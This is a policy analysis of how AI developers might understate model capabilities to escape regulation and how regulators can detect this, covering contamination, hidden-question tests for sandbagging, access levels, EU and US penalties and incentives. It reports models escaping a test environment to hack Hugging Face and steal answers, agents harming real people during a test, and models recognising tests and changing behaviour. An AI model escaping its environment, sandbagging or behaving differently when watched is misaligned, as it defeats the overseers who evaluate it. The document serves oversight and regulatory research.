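As of December 2026, nobody has publicly proved that a developer understated a model's capabilities to avoid a legal duty. The closest cases are disputes about companies' own thresholds, which are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores on these criteria are unsurprising because AI risk management is a young field, but companies can also easily interpret vague commitments in their own favor.

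In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The safety report for the release, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, treats the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it reached that level. The Midas Project read a High rating as also requiring safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

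In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. The company called its wording "ambiguous" and said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

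This case resembles the problem a regulator would face under the EU AI Act, because OpenAI avoided a costly safeguard by concluding that its model lacked a capability. The conclusion may have been correct. But when a company can't measure a capability well, who has the burden of proof matters a great deal. If the safeguard had applied unless OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, indirect tests might not have been enough.

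A more serious dispute followed in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* (2026), several experts argue that this met OpenAI's definition of "Critical", the level at which the company had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The founder of the Midas Project agreed that, read plainly, the definition was met, but conceded that it leaves room for dispute. It refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. Asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was carrying out a thorough review.

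OpenAI then made the opposite decision about Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed development and said Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published three and a half weeks after the August announcement, confirmed the rating and called Astra the first model the company had designated Critical, so OpenAI had evidently not given that rating to either of the models in the July attack.

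The Astra decision is evidence against the idea that companies always rate their models as low as they can. The new monitoring alone adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the decision is weaker evidence than it would have been before July, because a low rating would have been hard to defend after a public break-in.

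Anthropic has also made close judgments about its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2, the company's threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached a similar conclusion, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that Anthropic considered sufficient to keep it below the threshold.

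This reasoning is sensible for one release. Over many releases, small differences between successive models could add up to a large change, so a company also needs to compare each new model with the threshold itself. Anthropic had revised its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research by August 2026. A revision can correct poor wording, but outsiders can't tell whether it also changed the outcome unless the company reports its verdict under both the old and new versions.

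Numerical thresholds reduce this kind of dispute because a score of 0.94 is clearly below a threshold of 0.99, though people can still disagree about the test that produced the score.

### Training on the test

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet and many benchmarks are online. Contamination almost always raises scores, so it is of little use to a developer who wants a low score, but it still distorts a threshold.

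Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a fraction p of the rest right. If the memorised questions are no easier than the others, then:

Measured score = p + c × (1 − p)

GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond. A model of the same true ability that had memorised a fifth of the questions would score about 55%. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, that increase adds about 0.37 to the combined score, more than seven times the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Memorisation could therefore put a mediocre model in the regulated class, which would be a false inclusion.

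If the contaminated model is the reference model, the error is reversed. The threshold would rise from 0.99 to about 1.36, and a clean model with a true score of 1.2 would escape regulation (a false exclusion). The regulator should therefore check the reference model for contamination more carefully than any other. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests, so this check is hard to do from public information.

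A developer can benefit from training on data similar to a test's questions, even without the exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions modelled on the Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, while its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a developer could make the same gain on the Arena itself. For regulators, the experiment is a warning about fixed benchmarks in general, since a legal test would probably use one.

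A developer that wants to understate its model's abilities could also blame contamination for a high score, claiming that the model had merely memorised the answers. If that is true, the model should do noticeably worse on new questions of the same difficulty, provided it tries equally hard on both sets.

### What reporting standards require

STREAM is the most detailed of the reporting standards for dangerous capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, though some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. The table lists the requirements that would most help a regulator guard against understatement.

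| What the developer should report | What this could expose |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | A test of a weaker version than the one on sale |
| Safeguards active during the test | Refusals that count as wrong answers |
| Elicitation techniques | Poor prompts, missing tools or a small computing budget |
| Number of runs, typical results and margin of error | A result chosen from many |
| Results under other test conditions | A setup that lowers the score |
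| How people did, and how their test differed | A missing or unfair comparison |
| Which results would disprove the conclusion, and whether the developer fixed them in advance | A threshold reinterpreted after the test |
| Notable disagreements about the results | Experts who thought the model had crossed the line |

STREAM's checklist covers the evaluations that a developer reports but doesn't require a list of every evaluation the developer ran, so a company could describe four tests perfectly and leave out a fifth. Singh and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for the Arena, under which every submitted score would stay public permanently and each provider could test only a few versions at a time, perhaps three. A regulator could adapt this by requiring developers to register each official test before running it and to submit every result.

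Software that compiles published results can also miss omissions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that collects scattered evaluation records in a standard format. The system covers only what developers and others have published. Its automatic checks test whether an entry is accurate but not whether it is complete, so an entry can pass even if it omits the most important information.

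## How a regulator can check a developer's results

A developer can meet every reporting standard and still submit a score that is too low, so a regulator needs evidence from someone other than the developer. Car regulators learned this from Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years while polluting far more on the road.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software checked for signs of a test, such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emissions controls at full strength when it detected one. In ordinary driving it turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

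Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions test, so repeating it would not have exposed the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. According to their results, published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so Volkswagen could not easily blame the equipment.

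The gap did not prove intent. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, sixteen months after the independent road results came out, and only because regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale.

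An AI regulator can copy the method by testing the same product in a different way and including a comparable product as a control. The analogy is weaker in other respects. A general-purpose model has no single normal use, equivalent to driving on a road, to compare with the test. Car buyers couldn't see nitrogen oxides, but an AI company's customers soon notice what a model can do. Volkswagen's engineers also had to write the code that recognised the test, which left evidence for investigators, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

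### Checks without access to the model

The easiest precaution is to tell every developer exactly how to run the test. For question-and-answer benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the style of prompt, the number of runs and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The regulator could also supply the test software, built with Inspect, for example, an open-source package from the British government. The rules would forbid developers to train a model on the test questions, whether to raise its score or to lower it.

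Hobbhahn and colleagues' own trial casts doubt on their view that this much detail makes deliberate under-elicitation unlikely on question-and-answer tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored below chance on GPQA-diamond after running out of tokens, and the proposed instructions would not have prevented this because they set neither a maximum answer length nor a level of reasoning effort. The instructions also don't specify whether the developer must switch off safeguards that make the model refuse questions.

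Milder faults are harder to notice than a score below chance. If a model runs out of tokens on a fifth of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 56%, which looks like an ordinary result. The claim therefore seems right about prompts but wrong about reasoning models. A regulator could fix most of this problem by specifying the answer length, reasoning effort and model version, and by requiring developers to report how many questions went unanswered.

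A regulator can also compare the developer's filing with what the developer tells customers and investors, and with results that customers publish. This takes little more than an analyst's time. It would have revealed the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, for example. It works only for released models. A gap may also mean that the developer exaggerated in its advertising, or that the two tests used different tools, so the sensible next step is to ask the developer to explain it.

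The regulator can then check whether a score is plausible given the model's training compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues build on research in which a combined benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A regulator could fit such a line to known models and measure how far a new model is from it:

Deviation = (actual score − predicted score) / typical spread around the line

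If the predicted score is 1.4, the spread is 0.3 and the actual score is 0.8, the deviation is −2. If honest results follow a bell curve, about one model in 44 would score that low or lower. A regulator with 44 filings should therefore expect about one such result even if no developer cheats. A deviation of −2 justifies questioning the developer but not penalizing it.

The line also goes out of date, because developers get better results from the same compute every year. A line based on last year's models predicts too low a score for a strong new model, so an understated result may look normal. The developer also supplies the compute figure, though a regulator could check it against bills for machine time.

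### Testing the model again

Hidden questions take more work because somebody has to write them and keep them secret. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using them to detect both overfitting (doing well only on familiar questions) and sandbagging. If a developer has trained a model to fail the published questions, the model will probably do better on hidden ones of the same difficulty. The regulator can check that the two sets are equally difficult by giving both to several other models.

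Small gaps between scores on public and hidden questions are hard to detect. With 200 questions in each set and scores of around 50%, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points. To detect a gap of 5 points, a regulator needs about 800 questions in each set, which brings the standard error down to 2.5 points. Even then, comparing the scores won't reveal a poor setup that lowers both equally. The hidden questions also stop being hidden if the regulator sends them through the developer's servers and the developer keeps a record.

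For a better check, the regulator can run the tests itself and try to bring out the model's best performance. Under the limits that Hobbhahn and colleagues set, running their six suggested benchmarks would cost at most about $6,000 and take at most 18 working days per model. Other agent tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, can cost far more.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the regulator gets a substantially better score than the developer "with the same methods the model provider has claimed they were using", the regulator's score should take precedence. They don't define "substantially". For a model that scores about 44% on GPQA-diamond, the standard error of the difference between two three-run averages is at most 2.9 points. A gap of more than 6 points would therefore be hard to explain by chance.

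The rule works well when a developer misreports a score or runs the test badly by mistake. It doesn't help when a developer openly describes a poor method, because a regulator that follows the same method will get the same poor score. Limiting the rule to the provider's methods is still reasonable, because the threshold is the score of a reference model tested in the standard way, and comparing it with the score of a new model tested with better tools would be unfair. A regulator that wants to use its own elicitation should retest the reference model with the same setup.

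Trying many setups and keeping the best score also biases the result upward. If five setups are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, the highest of the five will be about 4 points too high on average. The regulator can correct this by running the winning setup again and using only the new score.

If prompts and tools don't bring out an ability, further training might. The tester fine-tunes the model on examples of the task and watches how quickly it improves. This can reveal an ability the model has but doesn't show, whatever the reason. The test requires specialists, computing power, and either a copy of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or a service that lets outsiders fine-tune the model.

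It can be hard to tell whether training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one. A regulator could give the same training to a second model that had the same low score and similar compute. If 200 examples raise the suspect model from 40% to 75% but the second model only from 40% to 46%, the suspect model probably had most of the ability already. If both rise to 75%, the training probably taught it to them. A model that doesn't improve may still have a hidden ability, because the tester may have chosen poor examples.

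### Records and people

Test logs, internal messages and interviews can show why a score is low, which retesting cannot. Reviewing this evidence takes a lot of skilled staff time, and the regulator needs either a legal right to it or the company's cooperation. Carefully reading even a few documents can uncover mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk that AI would automate research.

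METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic supplied non-public evidence for the review, including an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of research speed. METR concluded that the published evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. Without those tests, METR would probably have disagreed.

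Reviewers can only read what the company wrote down and agrees to show, so they also depend on staff who speak up. Whistleblower reports take a regulator little effort to receive, but it can't get one on demand, and the employee takes a serious personal risk. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, along with statistical analysis, to detect forbidden training on test questions. An employee may also know about a stronger unreleased model or a decision to choose the weaker of two setups. Because an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, a report is most useful for deciding which logs and messages to request.

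### What each level of access allows

The checks a regulator can run depend on the access the developer gives it. The easiest access to arrange is usually an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model.

| Access | What it allows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product or API | Public and hidden questions, and the tester's own prompts | Whether a refusal hides an ability, and which version is answering |
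| An API without safeguards and with all settings available | Fair tests of dangerous skills, with full reasoning effort and tools | Whether further training would reveal more |
| Fine-tuning access or the weights | Further training; with the weights, tests on the regulator's own machines | Why the developer reported a low score |
| Logs, internal documents and interviews | A history of the tests and the reasons for them | Whether the company has supplied everything relevant |
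| The same access as an employee | Searching for evidence without asking for each item, including on unreleased models | Anything that staff never recorded or won't discuss |

More access doesn't always justify the extra work. A tester with the weights but no documentation may need weeks to get the model to work as well as it does in the developer's product. A regulator who wants to find out whether a low score is an honest mistake could learn more from a few days with the logs than from a copy of the model.

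### What governments can demand

The European Union has the strongest formal powers described here. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains fully responsible for any answers a lawyer gives on its behalf.

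*Article 92* lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, evaluate a model itself to check compliance when the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from models in the systemic-risk class. If a developer used a low score to keep its model out of that class, the AI Office would apparently have to rely on the compliance ground and request information before it could test the model. A developer might also argue that its model isn't general-purpose and that these powers don't apply. The wording doesn't clearly settle who would have to prove what in such a dispute.

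Once the European Commission can evaluate a model, its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access through an API, internal access, and access to the source code, weights and the machines that run the model. Access can include everything the provider's own employees can see. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would help keep test questions secret. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

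The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they had contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may count against the people who know most about testing the leading models, because they have often learned by working with the companies that make them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, thinks the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

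Staffing may limit how often the AI Office tests models itself. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to a July report, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission also depends on hearing about problems in time. Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

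In the United States, testing before release depends on voluntary agreements with developers, so a developer that wanted to hide a capability could presumably decline to sign one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which prevents refusals from lowering the score.

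Under California's law, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, supports this approach but thinks the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a regulator restricts a model's tools for safety, the model may score lower than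 it would with an attacker's tools, so the regulator should report the restriction along with the result.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of an outside check is METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked with the company's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute. It also interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

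METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the speed-up significant but smaller than twofold in the public version, while in the private version its central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

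A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public statement was consistent with the estimate, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number. This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it gave METR the private version. Although this case concerns the speed of research rather than a benchmark score, a regulator applying any threshold should ask for the estimate and its margin of error, because "below 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97.

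METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's publications, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up. This concern is plausible and not only commercial, since faster competitors could also add to the risks. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose where redactions affected them.

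METR could not publish the evidence it saw, but a regulator could act on the same evidence without publishing it. For a regulator, the assessment's greater weakness is that METR worked from the company's records. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR could therefore question how Anthropic interpreted its benchmark scores, but had less opportunity to check whether the scores were too low.

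In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company thinks evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess. However, Anthropic offered this access voluntarily.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could prove or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Benchmark thresholds are easier to audit because somebody else can test a claim such as "this model scores 0.94 under the published procedure."

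### Models that recognise tests

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers it predicts the evaluators expect, then behave differently in daily use. This mainly matters for safety tests, where a model could appear better behaved than it is. But a model that recognises a capability test could also perform worse on it than in daily use, with or without the developer's knowledge.

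A regulator could ask a developer for records of how its models are used in ordinary work. OpenAI, for example, monitors its models during training and internal use. If a model fails to repair software in a test but staff use it for similar repairs every day, the test result is probably too low. Records of use are less controlled than a benchmark because nobody has matched the difficulty of the tasks, and they don't exist for a model that nobody has used yet.

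## Whether honest reporting pays

A regulator can't run every check on every model, so it will leave many developers' scores unchecked. Whether developers report honestly depends largely on what they gain by understating their models' capabilities, and on what they lose if customers see the low scores or the regulator discovers the understatement.

### What a developer gains

A developer that keeps a model out of a regulated class avoids the cost of that class's duties, which varies widely. Running Hobbhahn and colleagues' six benchmarks costs about $6,000, but safeguards cost much more. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, so a developer that spends €100 million a year on computing would pay about €20 million for something similar.

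Delaying a release can cost more. If a new model would bring in €10 million a week, a six-week safety review postpones €60 million of sales, and competitors may win some of those customers in the meantime. Honest testing also creates evidence that can be used against a developer in court if it records a dangerous ability and releases the model anyway.

Reliable estimates of the total cost are scarce, and companies that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate it. Their lobbying gives some evidence of what they expect to spend. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law throughout, which they would hardly have done if they expected ruinous costs. Large companies sometimes back rules that burden smaller competitors, but this law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. It mainly requires publication,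 incident reporting and audits, so the companies' support is weaker evidence about the cost of safeguards.

### What the market takes back

Customers and investors give developers a reason not to understate what their systems can do. A developer that published a low score for a strong model would lose business, and being caught lying can cost a company far more than the fine. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied American companies that had misreported their finances. They estimated that these companies lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties.

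But those companies had deceived their own investors. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. A company's reputation seems to suffer much more when it cheats its customers or investors than when it harms other people. Understating a dangerous ability is closer to the environmental case, because the customers get the model they paid for and the public bears the risk.

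A model that a company uses only internally has no customers. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for such use, normally every three months. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. A low rating therefore doesn't hurt the developer in the market, and the developer can still tell investors privately how good the model is.

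Most of a model's dangerous abilities don't attract customers either. A bank has no use for a chatbot's ability to help someone make a biological virus, and would probably prefer a chatbot without it. Hacking is a partial exception, since security firms will pay for a model that finds software flaws. A company may disclose a dangerous ability anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra.

A developer can also show customers one result and the regulator another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 95.4% on the same games, and both scores were accurate. A developer with two such scores could advertise the higher one and submit the lower one without losing any sales, but this would depend on the regulator not seeing the advertisement.

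Smaller firms near a threshold gain proportionately more from understating what their systems can do. Duties that cost €5 million a year take 0.25% of a €2 billion turnover but 10% of a €50 million turnover. A small firm also has less reputation to lose, and fewer outsiders test its models. The American state laws reduce this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large companies, whereas the EU sets no minimum revenue for its systemic-risk class.

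### French firms with 49 employees

In France, a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and take on many other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms clustered just below 50 employees. They estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and that the loss to society was equivalent to 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

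Some of these firms did stay small, but others may have under-reported their workforce. In a policy brief on French companies, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found a much weaker cluster at 49 employees in payroll-based records than in the firms' own tax declarations, which suggests that some larger firms had declared fewer than 50 employees.

An AI developer can likewise either train a weaker model or understate what its model can do. Training a weaker model loses it sales, just as a French firm that stops hiring at 49 employees loses output. Misreporting avoids that loss, so it should be more tempting wherever the regulator relies on the developer's own figures. The French comparison also suggests checking those figures against records that the company keeps for another purpose.

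A regulator could check its own filings for scores clustered just below the threshold. Suppose 40 models score close to the threshold, and honest scores are equally likely to fall on either side. The chance that 30 or more would fall below it is about one in 900. But few companies train models near the systemic-risk threshold, and with six filings, five or more would fall below it 11% of the time by chance.

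A cluster in training compute would also be ambiguous. Many leading models of 2026 apparently used less than 10^26 FLOP because their developers had become more efficient, and a developer that trains less to avoid a legal duty breaks no rule.

### Duties and penalties in December 2026

The EU has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Providers can be fined for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, so a provider that ignored an obviously faulty test could be liable even if it didn't intend to break the rules.

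The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it about a model over the compute threshold. Article 101 separately allows fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This phrase appears alongside formal requests for information, and it isn't clear whether it also covers what a provider volunteers in a notification. The Commission can avoid the question by formally requesting the same results.

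Compute estimates leave some room for understatement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), an estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A provider whose model took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train could report 0.98 × 10^25, just under the 10^25 threshold, and stay within that margin. It would have to document its assumptions, so a reviewer could check whether they all lowered the figure.

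California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Reporting a false score for designing biological weapons might break both rules, though misreporting a translation score would probably break neither.

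The ban excludes statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone doesn't protect a developer that had good reason to doubt its result. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million can break the ban without facing a fine under this law.

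New York copied the ban and raised the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also allows a penalty of $1,000 a day if a large developer fails to correct false information in its registration. The registration covers things like ownership and contact details, so this penalty wouldn't apply to a false test result. But a new state office may add reporting rules and could use them to ask for details of tests.

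Illinois has the same ban and penalties as New York, with annual outside audits from 2028. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and checks compliance with the section containing the ban on false statements. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the findings. The audits should make misleading statements riskier, although the auditor doesn't have to retest the model.

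| | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| False statements covered | Information supplied to the Commission | Catastrophic risk, its management, and compliance with the developer's own framework | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
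| Who can be fined | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California |

Earlier versions of the American bills had much higher penalties. California lawmakers cut theirs from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Penalties in earlier versions of New York's bill started at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

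Older laws apply alongside these. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people misled, so misleading 400 customers could lead to a $1 million penalty. American securities law forbids materially false statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. A developer that tells the Commission its model is mediocre but tells investors the model leads the field has probably misled one of them. These laws are less effective against an understated score in a confidential filing that no customer or investor sees.

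Congress has not passed a comparable law. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

### Whistleblowers and enforcement so far

Employees can make detection much more likely, especially if the law protects them. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the law or a substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

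These special protections cover only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs ordinary capability tests may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections, although outside testers may be the first to notice a suspicious result. Illinois's law includes California's protections, while New York's has none of its own, as DLA Piper points out.

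The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of the Act. The AI Office has added complaint channels for the public and for firms that build on a provider's model. Those firms may be especially useful sources because they work with the model every day and would know if it performed far better than its official score suggests.

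None of these AI laws provides for paying informants. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A 30% share of California's maximum penalty would be $300,000, which may not compensate a well-paid researcher for risking their career.

Enforcement has so far followed visible incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, while lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. Euronews reported the investigation first, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models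 in extreme cases. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider yet.

California has gone further, formally investigating the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and suing OpenAI in mid-November. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also calls the company a public nuisance in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

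These cases concern break-ins and safety claims rather than understated test scores. They show that regulators will act after a publicly visible incident, but an understated score may not cause one for years, if ever.

### When honesty is the cheaper choice

For a developer that cares only about money, honesty pays when

q × F + L > G

where q is the probability of detection, F is the fine, L is the expected loss of reputation and sales, and G is the gain from understating. L has two parts. The developer loses sales, S, if customers see the low score, whether or not anyone discovers that it is false. If somebody does discover this, the developer also suffers damage to its reputation, R. The condition then becomes:

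q × (F + R) + S > G

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €2 billion would gain €40 million by understating a dangerous ability. The chance of detection is 20%, and exposure would cost it €100 million in lost business. If customers saw the low score, it would lose another €60 million. These figures are invented. The table treats a euro as worth a dollar and uses the maximum fines, which are 3% of turnover (€60 million) in the EU and $1 million for one violation in California.

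| Expected cost of understating, in millions | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fine (20% of the maximum) | 12 | 0.2 |
| Damage to reputation (20% of 100) | 20 | 20 |
| Total if the low score is confidential | 32 | 20.2 |
| Sales lost if customers see the low score | 60 | 60 |
| Total if the low score is public | 92 | 80.2 |

If the low score is public, understating costs the developer far more than the €40 million gain in both places, and the lost sales alone exceed that gain. If the score is confidential, understating is profitable in both. Whether customers see the score therefore matters more than either fine, which is a good reason to publish the results developers submit. Publication deters understating less for dangerous abilities, because a low score on those loses no sales.

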